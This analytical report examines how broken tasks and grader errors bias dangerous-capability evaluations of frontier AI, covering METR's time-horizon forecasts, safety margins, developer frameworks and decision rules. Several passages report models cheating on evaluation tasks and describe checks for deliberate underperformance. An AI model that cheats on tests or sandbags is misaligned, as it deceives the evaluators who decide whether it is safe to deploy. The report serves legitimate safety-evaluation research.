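The seven tasks were only 4% of the 170, so the defect rate alone would be a poor guide to the correction. Part of the reason is the shape of the curve. Suppose a share *d* of tasks at every length is unsolvable. The measured 50% time horizon is then the length at which the model passes half of all tasks, and to do that it must pass more than half of the working ones. Reading this length off the curve gives a correction factor of

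(1 − 2*d*)^(−1/β)

for the 50% time horizon, and (1 − 5*d*)^(−1/β) for the 80% one. The table uses the slope of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Unsolvable at every length | Multiply the 50% time horizon by | Multiply the 80% time horizon by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.14 | 1.42 |
| 10% | 1.31 | 2.32 |
| 20% | 1.86 | No measured horizon, since no model can pass more than 80% |

By this formula, a 4% defect rate spread evenly would raise the 50% time horizon by about 11%. The actual increase was more than twice that, which would make sense if the seven tasks were mostly long. A strong model passes most short tasks, so the few long ones largely determine where its curve crosses 50%. These factors are approximate, because METR fits a new curve when it removes tasks and gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones.

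Developers who state a threshold as a time horizon therefore need to remove the suspect tasks and recalculate the horizon, as METR did, rather than convert a defect rate into a margin by simple division. If their safety argument concerns reliability at 80% or above, the same defects require a much larger correction.

#### Whether the confidence interval already covers the defects

METR considered the 28% small compared with its 95% confidence interval, which ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and left its risk conclusion unchanged. Each end of the interval differs from the central estimate by a factor of about 2.2, so a factor of 1.28 does look minor in comparison.

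But the interval doesn't account for the correction. METR calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task set, including the broken tasks. It shows how much the result depends on which tasks were drawn, but almost every sample contains some broken tasks that lower the result. Removing them shifts the whole interval up. If the upper end rose in the same proportion as the central estimate, it would go from 5 hours 50 minutes to about 7 hours 30 minutes.

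METR still had good reasons to think the risk was low. Its agents usually did worse in messy real settings than on its tasks, and other benchmarks pointed to a modest improvement over GPT-5. METR warned that its correction was "highly biased" because it had looked for defects only among failures, but it expected that removing other spurious failures would raise the estimate somewhat further.

### Carrying the 28% into the six-month forecast

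The more important comparison is with METR's forecast. METR drew many random samples of its data and used each to estimate both the current time horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models. It then projected each pair of estimates forward, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI was already using a similarly capable model internally. Only 2.5% of the forecasts exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR took that figure as its worst case.

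METR believed that most reasonable ways of making the forecast would give a time horizon below 20 hours. It also thought that either danger would require a time horizon longer than 20 hours, so 20 hours is a cautious reference level.

METR did not apply the 28% to this worst case. The calculation that follows does so, and neither the method nor the result is METR's. A forecast of this kind multiplies the current time horizon by a growth factor. If the starting point should be 28% higher and the growth factor is right, the forecast should also be 28% higher:

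13 hours 25 minutes × 1.28 = about 17 hours.

Adding the missing 46 minutes to the forecast gives 14 hours 11 minutes, which is too low because the missing ability would have grown along with the rest.

The corrected worst case is still under 20 hours. But correcting for seven broken tasks shrinks the gap by more than half, from 6 hours 35 minutes to about 2 hours 50 minutes.

| Step | Multiply by | 50% time horizon |
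|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | | 2 h 42 min |
| Sampling error, up to the top of the interval | 2.2 | 5 h 50 min |
| Growth to April 2026 | 2.3 | 13 h 25 min |
| Seven defective tasks | 1.28 | About 17 h |
| Room left below the reference level | 1.16 | 20 h |

The split between sampling error and growth is rough because METR's simulation combined them. Further defects that raised the estimate by another 16% would close the gap.

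The table has no row for other sources of under-measurement because METR tried to rule them out instead of allowing for them. It found that two alternative agent programs seemed to do worse than its own, and that using more than about five million tokens per attempt brought little improvement. It also examined 81 records of the model's reasoning and saw no sign of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI gave assurances on some of these points, which METR did not verify. If the checks missed something, the table's only allowance for it is the last 16%.

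#### Could the growth rate be wrong too?

The calculation assumes that the defects did not distort the growth rate. GPT-5's identical increase is only weak evidence for this, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were almost equally capable. Much older models would probably have failed the seven tasks even if the tasks had worked, so removing the tasks would barely change those models' time horizons. If so, the newest models improved faster than METR's trend showed.

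If removing the tasks had not changed the estimate for a model released a year earlier, the yearly growth factor would rise by 28%, just as the current estimate did. Over the roughly seven months METR's forecast covers, including the 60 days, the growth factor would rise by about 16%. The worst case would then be just under 20 hours, leaving almost no gap. This illustration is at the upper end because METR fitted its trend to several models over several years.

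Other errors work in the opposite direction. METR explained in a March 2026 post that its estimates of how long people need for the longest tasks are probably too high, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, enough to cancel the 28%. But METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%, so a developer making an inability claim should not count on the offset.

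#### A test that may not reach the threshold

A margin is useful only if the test can detect when a model has crossed the threshold. METR checked this by imagining an agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. Its time horizon was about 10 hours on all the tasks and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic ones.

Even the shorter figure, 10 hours, is generous in one respect, because it is based on the luckiest agent for each task. But a future model might pass working tasks that no agent had yet passed, so 10 hours is not a strict ceiling. Still, it is lower than the 13 hours 25 minutes in METR's worst case. With the broken tasks included, a model that reached the worst case might have scored too low for anyone to notice that it had.

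A simple pass rate has the same problem if the threshold is above the highest score that the broken tasks allow. The proper solution is to repair the tasks, although a wide enough margin would technically solve the problem too.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a measurement with no usable margin

METR also confirmed that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated in 14 of 385 runs. It marked those runs as failures, which lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. When METR counted them as successes and also removed the seven problematic tasks, the time horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR said still seemed far from concerning. However, applying that increase to the forecast in the same way as the 28% would raise the worst case to about 26 hours, past the reference level. The 26-hour figure is too pessimistic as a best guess, because METR considered the cheating unambiguous.

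By June 2026 the scoring decision mattered far more than any other part of the calculation. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of agent program.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
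| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Each treatment makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it had attempted the tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, which produces false negatives if it had the ability. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded every time, which risks false positives. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have revealed the most about such a strong model, so that treatment isn't neutral either.

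The usual rule is the least cautious of the three for an inability claim. A developer could not fix this with a wider margin, because covering the highest estimate would require a margin of at least 24-fold, and the test could then clear almost no model. Evaluators would learn more by changing the tasks to make cheating impossible and rerunning them.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weaker evidence than a working test, because no one can tell from the trend alone whether a particular model has departed from it.

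### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* promise to use a safety margin. Measure 4.1 of its safety chapter tells them to define measurable levels of risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, and to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They have to include a margin in that decision. It must suit the risk in question and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

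- the sources of risk, for example if capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if evaluators failed to bring out the model's full ability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, for example if someone gets around them.

The code doesn't mention broken tasks, but they are a limitation of the assessment. A pure inability argument doesn't rely on safeguards, so its margin depends on the other two areas.

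The separate rules on drawing out ability would not fix a broken task. According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), they require developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods, such as adjusting computing time, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. If a task depends on a server that is switched off, none of these methods helps the model to reach it.

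To make use of past accuracy, a developer could record how much each earlier score rose after evaluators repaired the test, then base the next margin on the larger increases. METR's 28% would be one entry. The record could also include forecasts. By March 2026, the highest time horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That was not far below the worst case METR had forecast for OpenAI's models by April. The model came from a different developer and was tested on a revised set of tasks, and its time horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR used only the private tasks. The result is still a reason not to treat such a worst case as remote.

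Measure 7.2 also requires a developer to send the Commission's AI Office a report before releasing a model in the EU. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated", and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A developer could give a defect rate as one of these conditions, for instance by stating that the claim would no longer hold if more than 10% of the hardest tasks turned out to be broken.

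The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If defects had spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would give the AI Office only a 41% chance of seeing at least one spoiled run. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so when an inability claim depends on the test.

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared it, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Developers who don't sign must show compliance another way. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*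 (2025).

### Margins in developers' own frameworks

The first version of Anthropic's policy set a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer, which meant roughly that a model should remain below a threshold even if the company scaled it up six times. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions.

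The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a model's capabilities to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The July 2026 version sets no numerical margin and relies mainly on written arguments about risk. Anthropic was right that the available methods couldn't set a precise margin. But a rough number with a stated basis would let outsiders check whether newly discovered task defects had used up the margin, which they can't do with "sufficiently far away".

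Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest early-warning system. For each Critical Capability Level, the company sets an alert threshold, like the one in its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, to give warning before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" becomes too small, the company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. The framework does not specify the buffer's size. The first version, published in May 2024, also justified the buffer by the gap between rounds of testing.

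Defective tasks can use up a safety margin that was sized only for growth in capability. Suppose a model at the critical level would score 60% on a test without defects, and the alert threshold is 45%. If a quarter of the tasks are unsolvable, that model scores 45%, so the alert comes only once the model has reached the critical level.

Google DeepMind also allows itself to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the threshold was set too low. But before raising the threshold, the company should check the failed tasks for defects, which may make the model seem further from the critical level than it is.

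OpenAI's thresholds are harder to compare. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI described in May 2026 as still the foundation of its approach, promises measurable thresholds. But when the Future of Life Institute compared five developers' frameworks with Measure 4.1 in November 2025, it found no clear link between OpenAI's High and Critical levels and particular test scores. Without such a link, a reader can't tell how many points a defect would have to take off a model's score to hide that the model had crossed a level.

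The same comparison covered Meta's and xAI's policies, in versions from July and August 2025. Meta used an intermediate level as a kind of early warning. It would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, even if the model could not yet uniquely enable one. xAI set numerical limits, one of which required its model to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions on biology and chemistry. That limit applies to how often the model answers, not to whether it can, but grading errors can undermine it in a similar way. If the grader misses a fifth of the prohibited answers, a model that answers 6% of the questions appears to answer 4.8% and meets the limit.

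None of these early-warning levels or limits depends on a measured defect rate. The comparison leaves out more than half of the twelve developers that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted as having published policies.

Developers could tie a margin to defects within the kind of framework they already use. Google DeepMind, for example, could audit the tasks nearest a critical level, estimate a cautious upper limit on the share that are unsolvable, and lower the alert threshold in proportion. In the example above, a limit of 25% would lower the threshold from 45% to about 34%. If it then repaired the tasks and a new audit put the limit at 5%, the threshold could rise to about 43%. Developers would then have a reason to look for false negatives, because finding and repairing the defects that cause them would let developers narrow the margin.

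## Decision rules when a missed capability costs more than a false alarm

The EU's code requires a safety margin but lets the developer choose its width and decide what to do when a score falls inside it. Both decisions depend on the consequences of each possible mistake. A developer who clears a dangerous model may enable an attack, whereas one who restricts a harmless model loses some sales and inconveniences some users.

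### The expected-loss rule

Let *L* be the cost of wrongly clearing a dangerous model divided by the cost of wrongly restricting a harmless one. If a needless restriction costs 1 unit, a missed capability costs *L* units. When the probability that the model is dangerous is *P*, clearing it has an expected cost of *L* × *P*, and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − *P*. Clearing is therefore the better choice only if

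*P* / (1 − *P*) ≤ 1/*L*.

The left side is the odds that the model is dangerous. With *L* = 100, those odds can be at most 1 to 100, a probability just under 1%.

Since the likelihood ratio of a result multiplies the prior odds, clearing the model requires

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (*L* × prior odds).

Kaur derives the same rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With *L* = 100 and even prior odds, the ratio must be 0.01 or lower. Reaching that ratio can take a very large sample when a test looks for harmful outputs. If an unsafe model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts and an acceptable model does so on 0.5%, Kaur calculates that the evaluator needs 915 prompts with no harmful output. If the unsafe rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate is again half that, the evaluator needs 92,097.

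Capability tests usually need fewer trials, because a capable model should pass more often. The table assumes that a capable model passes 15% of tasks, an incapable one passes none, and *L* is 100.

| Probability before the test that the model is capable | Likelihood ratio needed | Straight failures needed if the test certainly works | Straight failures needed with a 5% chance of a shared fault |
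|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 15 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 29 | No number is enough |
| 80% | 0.0025 | 37 | No number is enough |

No number of failed tasks is enough in two of the rows, because the likelihood ratio can't fall below the probability of a fault that makes every task fail. Starting from even odds, if that probability is 5%, failures alone can't justify clearing the model when *L* is 20 or more.

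A developer in this position should spend money on checking the test harness before buying more tasks. Suppose the model has failed 20 tasks and the ratio is 0.087. Another 80 failures would lower it only to 0.05. If checks on the harness instead cut the chance of a shared fault to 0.5%, another 13 failures would bring the ratio below 0.01.

One positive control may not be enough. In the earlier example, a passing control still left a 1.04% chance of a fault that would stop only the tested model, which is slightly too high for *L* = 100. The developer would also have to show that the tested model can pass easy tasks in the same harness.

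### Four practical rules on one test

A developer could also use a simpler rule that requires no prior odds. A hypothetical test of 100 hacking tasks with a threshold of 15% shows how four such rules compare. Reference solutions have shown that 60 of the tasks can be solved. Nobody has checked the other 40. Ten of those can be solved and 30 are impossible, but the developer doesn't know which are which.

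The developer normally clears a model if the exact 95% upper bound on its pass rate is below 15%. This allows up to eight passes in 100 tasks, or four in 60. The table shows the results for a harmless model that can do 5% of working tasks and a dangerous one exactly at the threshold.

| Rule | Restricts the harmless model (false alarm) | Clears the dangerous model (miss) |
|---|---|---|
| Count every recorded failure | 1% | 26% |
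| Count only tasks known to be solvable | 18% | 4% |
| Count unchecked failures as successes | 100% | 0% |
| Refuse any inability claim if more than 10% of 20 audited tasks are broken | 98% | 0.6% |
| Treat the threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule it out | At least 18% | At most 4% |

The top row shows the practice of counting every failure, which the other four rules are meant to replace. This practice misses the dangerous model about five times as often as the intended 5%.

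Counting only solvable tasks brings the miss rate back below 5%. It also causes more false alarms, since the test now has 60 tasks instead of 100, and requires writing reference solutions. A developer could game the rule by waiting for the results and verifying only tasks the model had failed, which would make the score zero. The developer should therefore choose which tasks to verify before the test, then add any others that the model genuinely passes.

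If unchecked failures count as successes, the rule cannot clear any model on this test until the developer repairs some of the 30 impossible tasks, because those alone exceed the limit of eight. If the developer repaired 27 and confirmed every failure on a working task, the rule would clear the harmless model 64% of the time. But the developer would have a motive to confirm failures carelessly. Reviewers can also disagree widely about the same runs, as they did in the audit by Dong and colleagues, so a developer could look for a lenient one.

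A limit on the defect rate is easy for outsiders to enforce, but it wastes evidence. In the example, it nearly always discards the results from 60 sound tasks because of faults in other tasks. Even below the limit, the developer could miss the dangerous model. If 10 of the 100 tasks were impossible and the developer counted every failure, this would happen 6% of the time. A developer could also game the rule by adding 200 tasks that work but are far too hard for any current model. Without any repairs, this would lower the defect rate from 30% to 10% and reduce the model's score.

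Treating the threshold as crossed by default can be combined with any of the other rules. On the 60 solvable tasks, up to four passes would rule out a capability of 15%, and 15 or more would show that the model is above it. Five to 14 passes would show neither. A developer who restricted models only after proof of danger would clear a model at the 15% threshold 97% of the time, and even a model that can do 25% of the tasks about 45% of the time. The precautionary default avoids this, but it produces extra false alarms when the developer has doubts that the score doesn't capture, such as whether better prompts would help. This is why its figures in the table are limits. A developer could most easily game the rule by declaring the threshold crossed and then applying weak safeguards.

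#### Which rule costs least

If half of all models are like the harmless one, half are like the dangerous one, and *L* is 100, counting only solvable tasks leads to an average loss of 2.2 units per model. Restricting every model without testing it would lead to an average loss of only 0.5. The usual 95% confidence level is too lenient when the losses from the two errors are this unequal.

With the same 60 tasks, the expected-loss rule allows only one pass. This lowers the average loss to 0.44 but restricts the harmless model 81% of the time. With 200 solvable tasks, the rule allows 14 passes and restricts the harmless model only 8% of the time. Once a developer has good reason to trust the test, adding tasks is worthwhile because it lets a cautious rule restrict harmless models less often.

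### Precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a precautionary default in the company's policy in 2025. Stronger safeguards applied if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic used this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model's weights and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold for requiring ASL-3 was that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, much like the later CB-1. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after releasing its previous model that it would apply these protections to its next most advanced one, even if it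 had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready in time and to start improving them.

One of the main tests was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk.

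Opus 4's uplift was therefore below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was reasonable given how small the trial was. The control group scored 25% plus or minus 13 points, and if its true score were 20%, the same 63% would be an uplift of 3.15. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70, and Anthropic released it under the ordinary safeguards.

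The reasons Anthropic gave were mainly signs of greater ability. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that counted as evidence of crossing the threshold, and outside experts found that it increased risk in parts of the process. Anthropic did not cite task defects as a reason, though it did remark in general that tests of dangerous capabilities are "inherently challenging".

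Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27. This result weighed against ASL-3, but Anthropic rated the scoring as unreliable because people had graded the answers. Grading errors could have hidden some of the model's ability, though Anthropic did not cite that possibility as a reason for ASL-3.

Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of AI research tasks, less than the 0.440 of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic thought that prompts tuned for the older model might explain some of the gap, but it still treated the result as well below its limit of 0.6. That conclusion would be wrong only if the prompts or other faults had hidden about two-fifths of the model's true score. That would be a large error, but the newer model's lower score was a reason to repeat the test with better prompts before relying on the result.

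OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it stated in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It presented the decision as a precaution about the model's abilities, not as a response to broken tasks.

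### A threshold met by expectation

In 2025, Anthropic acted because it couldn't rule a capability out, but in November 2026 it declared its threshold for AI-accelerated research met because of what it expected. That threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the earlier pace, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic must "observe or expect" such a doubling for the policy to apply.

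Zinner points out that the securities filing does not contradict the tentative claim Anthropic made a day earlier that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, because the claim is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

In August, doubt alone had not been enough to count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that it "seems plausible" that the company exceeded this factor overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports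 that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not. A strict precautionary default would have treated that much doubt as a crossing.

The known doubts about the evidence had little to do with defective tasks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside reader's summary, notes that the company's best task-based tests were saturated. Models already scored near the top, which left few failures for a defect to explain. Anthropic's report itself described much of the evidence as coming from lagging indicators, which reveal faster research only after it has happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations.

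The decision is still relevant to inability claims, because it shows that a developer can act without waiting for a test to detect a threshold crossing. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

### Standards for uplift studies

Uplift trials can also produce false negatives. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes reversing the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. It criticises existing studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples and missing control conditions.

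Vaccaro and colleagues first recommend that studies have at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold one. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. Behavioural researchers often aim for 80%, which means missing a real effect of that size one time in five.

They also reject "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Suppose a small trial estimates an uplift of 2, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 6. The difference is not statistically significant, because the interval includes 1 (no uplift), but the interval also includes a dangerous fivefold uplift. An equivalence test checks whether the study can exclude effects outside limits chosen in advance, usually with two one-sided tests, one for each limit. For an inability claim, only the test against the upper limit matters, and it has the same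 form as the earlier test that starts by assuming the model has reached the threshold.

The cautious way to correct for multiple hypotheses depends on whether a study is a search for uplift or an equivalence test, because the two start from opposite hypotheses. Vaccaro and colleagues favour lenient corrections in a search for uplift, because strict ones such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Bonferroni in equivalence tests, where it makes claims of a missing capability harder to support. A developer who applied the lenient advice to an equivalence test would weaken the protection against false claims of safety.

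A faulty task or grader can distort a study's result even when its statistical power is high. Suppose that, with a sound grader, people working without the model would score 20% and people working with it would score 100%, a fivefold uplift. If the grader wrongly rejects 30% of the good work in both groups, the scores fall to 14% and 70%, and the uplift is still fivefold. But if it rejects only unusual solutions, which people find only with the model's help, the scores might be 20% and 70%. The measured uplift would then be 3.5-fold, and a larger sample would make the researchers more confident in that wrong figure.

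### Are the costs and the prior just guesses?

Nobody can measure *L* for a catastrophe that has never happened, and people disagree about the prior odds. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that risk estimates for advanced AI are more qualitative than those for nuclear engineering. The numbers developers do have often come from experts rather than historical data. A formula can make such guesses look more exact than they are.

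However, a developer can't avoid the guess by using a conventional confidence level. Someone who clears every model whose 95% upper bound is below the threshold has also chosen how to weigh the two errors, without saying so. Kaur recommends publishing *L* and the prior odds with the result so that readers can disagree with them.

Evaluators can avoid choosing a value of *L* by reporting the break-even value, which is the largest *L* at which clearing the model still makes sense. It equals 1 divided by the product of the likelihood ratio and the prior odds. In the 60-task example, comparing the 5% and 15% models with even prior odds, the break-even *L* is about 236 after one pass and about 6 after four. Most people who worry about catastrophe would agree that an *L* of 6 is too low, even if they disagree about whether it should be 50 or 500. If the prior probability of danger is 80% instead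 of 50%, both break-even values fall to a quarter of these figures.

### Does a very large *L* forbid everything?

If a missed capability could kill millions of people and a false alarm costs a few weeks of sales, *L* might be a million. A developer starting from even odds would then need a likelihood ratio of one in a million. No realistic check could make a shared fault that improbable, so the rule would never clear a model that had any real chance of being dangerous.

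This is a serious objection if restricting a model means never releasing it. Usually the developer has other options. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes thresholds at which a capability could enable extreme harm from thresholds for acceptable deployment once safeguards are in place. Crossing one of the capability thresholds does not by itself forbid release. An invented example shows how the costs change when safeguards are an option:

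| Action | Cost if the model is harmless | Cost if it is dangerous | Expected cost at an 8% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 0 | 10,000 | 800 |
| Release with safeguards that prevent 99% of the harm | 1 | 101 | 9 |
| Do not release | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Here the large potential harm rules out a release without safeguards but not a release with them. Withholding the model is better only if the chance of danger is above 49%. This result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work, so the developer now relies on a control argument instead of an inability argument and needs evidence that the safeguards are effective. Safeguards may also be unavailable, for example when a developer publishes the weights and users can remove the protections.

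The estimated cost of restriction must be realistic too. Anthropic expected the filters on Opus 4 to block some legitimate requests and require more computing power. Omitting these costs makes *L* too large.

### Can repeated precaution empty a threshold of meaning?

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 under the same protections as Opus 4, again as a precaution, according to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*. If a developer treats every new model as dangerous, the threshold no longer distinguishes between models, and the developer has less reason to find out which ones have crossed it. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was already unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had.

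The safeguards may be the same whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or just can't be shown to be below it. But the difference matters for the next threshold, because a developer who never resolved the doubt about the lower one has a poor idea of how far the model is from the higher one. A precautionary decision should therefore come with a review date and a description of the results that would reverse it. Anthropic did part of this in 2025 by stating that it might remove or adjust Opus 4's protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. It now treats its recent models as past the similar CB-1 threshold. So even if Opus 4 was below the threshold, the precaution gave the company experience with safeguards it would soon need.

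If crossing a threshold has few consequences, declaring the crossing early is easy but gives little protection. In November 2026 Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met its research threshold. Zinner describes planned measures such as recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for insider threats. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

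*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the criticism that vaguely defined capability levels can fail to trigger safeguards because people interpret them differently. As one remedy, it cites UK government guidance recommending specific, testable observations that would lead different observers to the same conclusion.

### Fixing the rule before the results

Many of these problems are easier to manage if the developer chooses the decision rule before testing the model. Kaur recommends registering the decision criteria, the sampling plan, and the rates the test should detect in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes run a registry for uplift studies, with independent review of the methods, and keep it secure because publishing the details could aid misuse.

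The registered rule should specify how to handle defective tasks. Suppose a developer clears models that pass at most four of 60 solvable tasks, and its model passes six. An engineer then finds faults in three of the tasks the model passed, and the developer drops those tasks. The model now has three passes in 57, which is low enough to clear it. The faults may be real, but the developer would probably not have looked for them if the model had passed only four tasks.

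To prevent this, the people who decide whether a task is broken could first judge it from the instructions, the grader and other solvers' runs, without knowing the tested model's results. They will miss some defects that only the model's own runs reveal. To catch these, the rule could require them to examine the model's passes and failures with equal care, then repair the broken tasks and rerun the model on them instead of dropping them.

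A fixed rule can still leave room for extra caution. Anthropic's uplift limit of 2.8 would have allowed it to treat the Opus 4 trial as reassuring, but it chose not to. A developer could allow exceptions that add caution but require a new test for any that would clear a model. The developer also needs to keep the threshold stable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that the August 2026 report replaced simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones. More detail can make a threshold easier to apply, but if the definition changes after a model's results are known, the developer should report the decision under both the old wording and the new.
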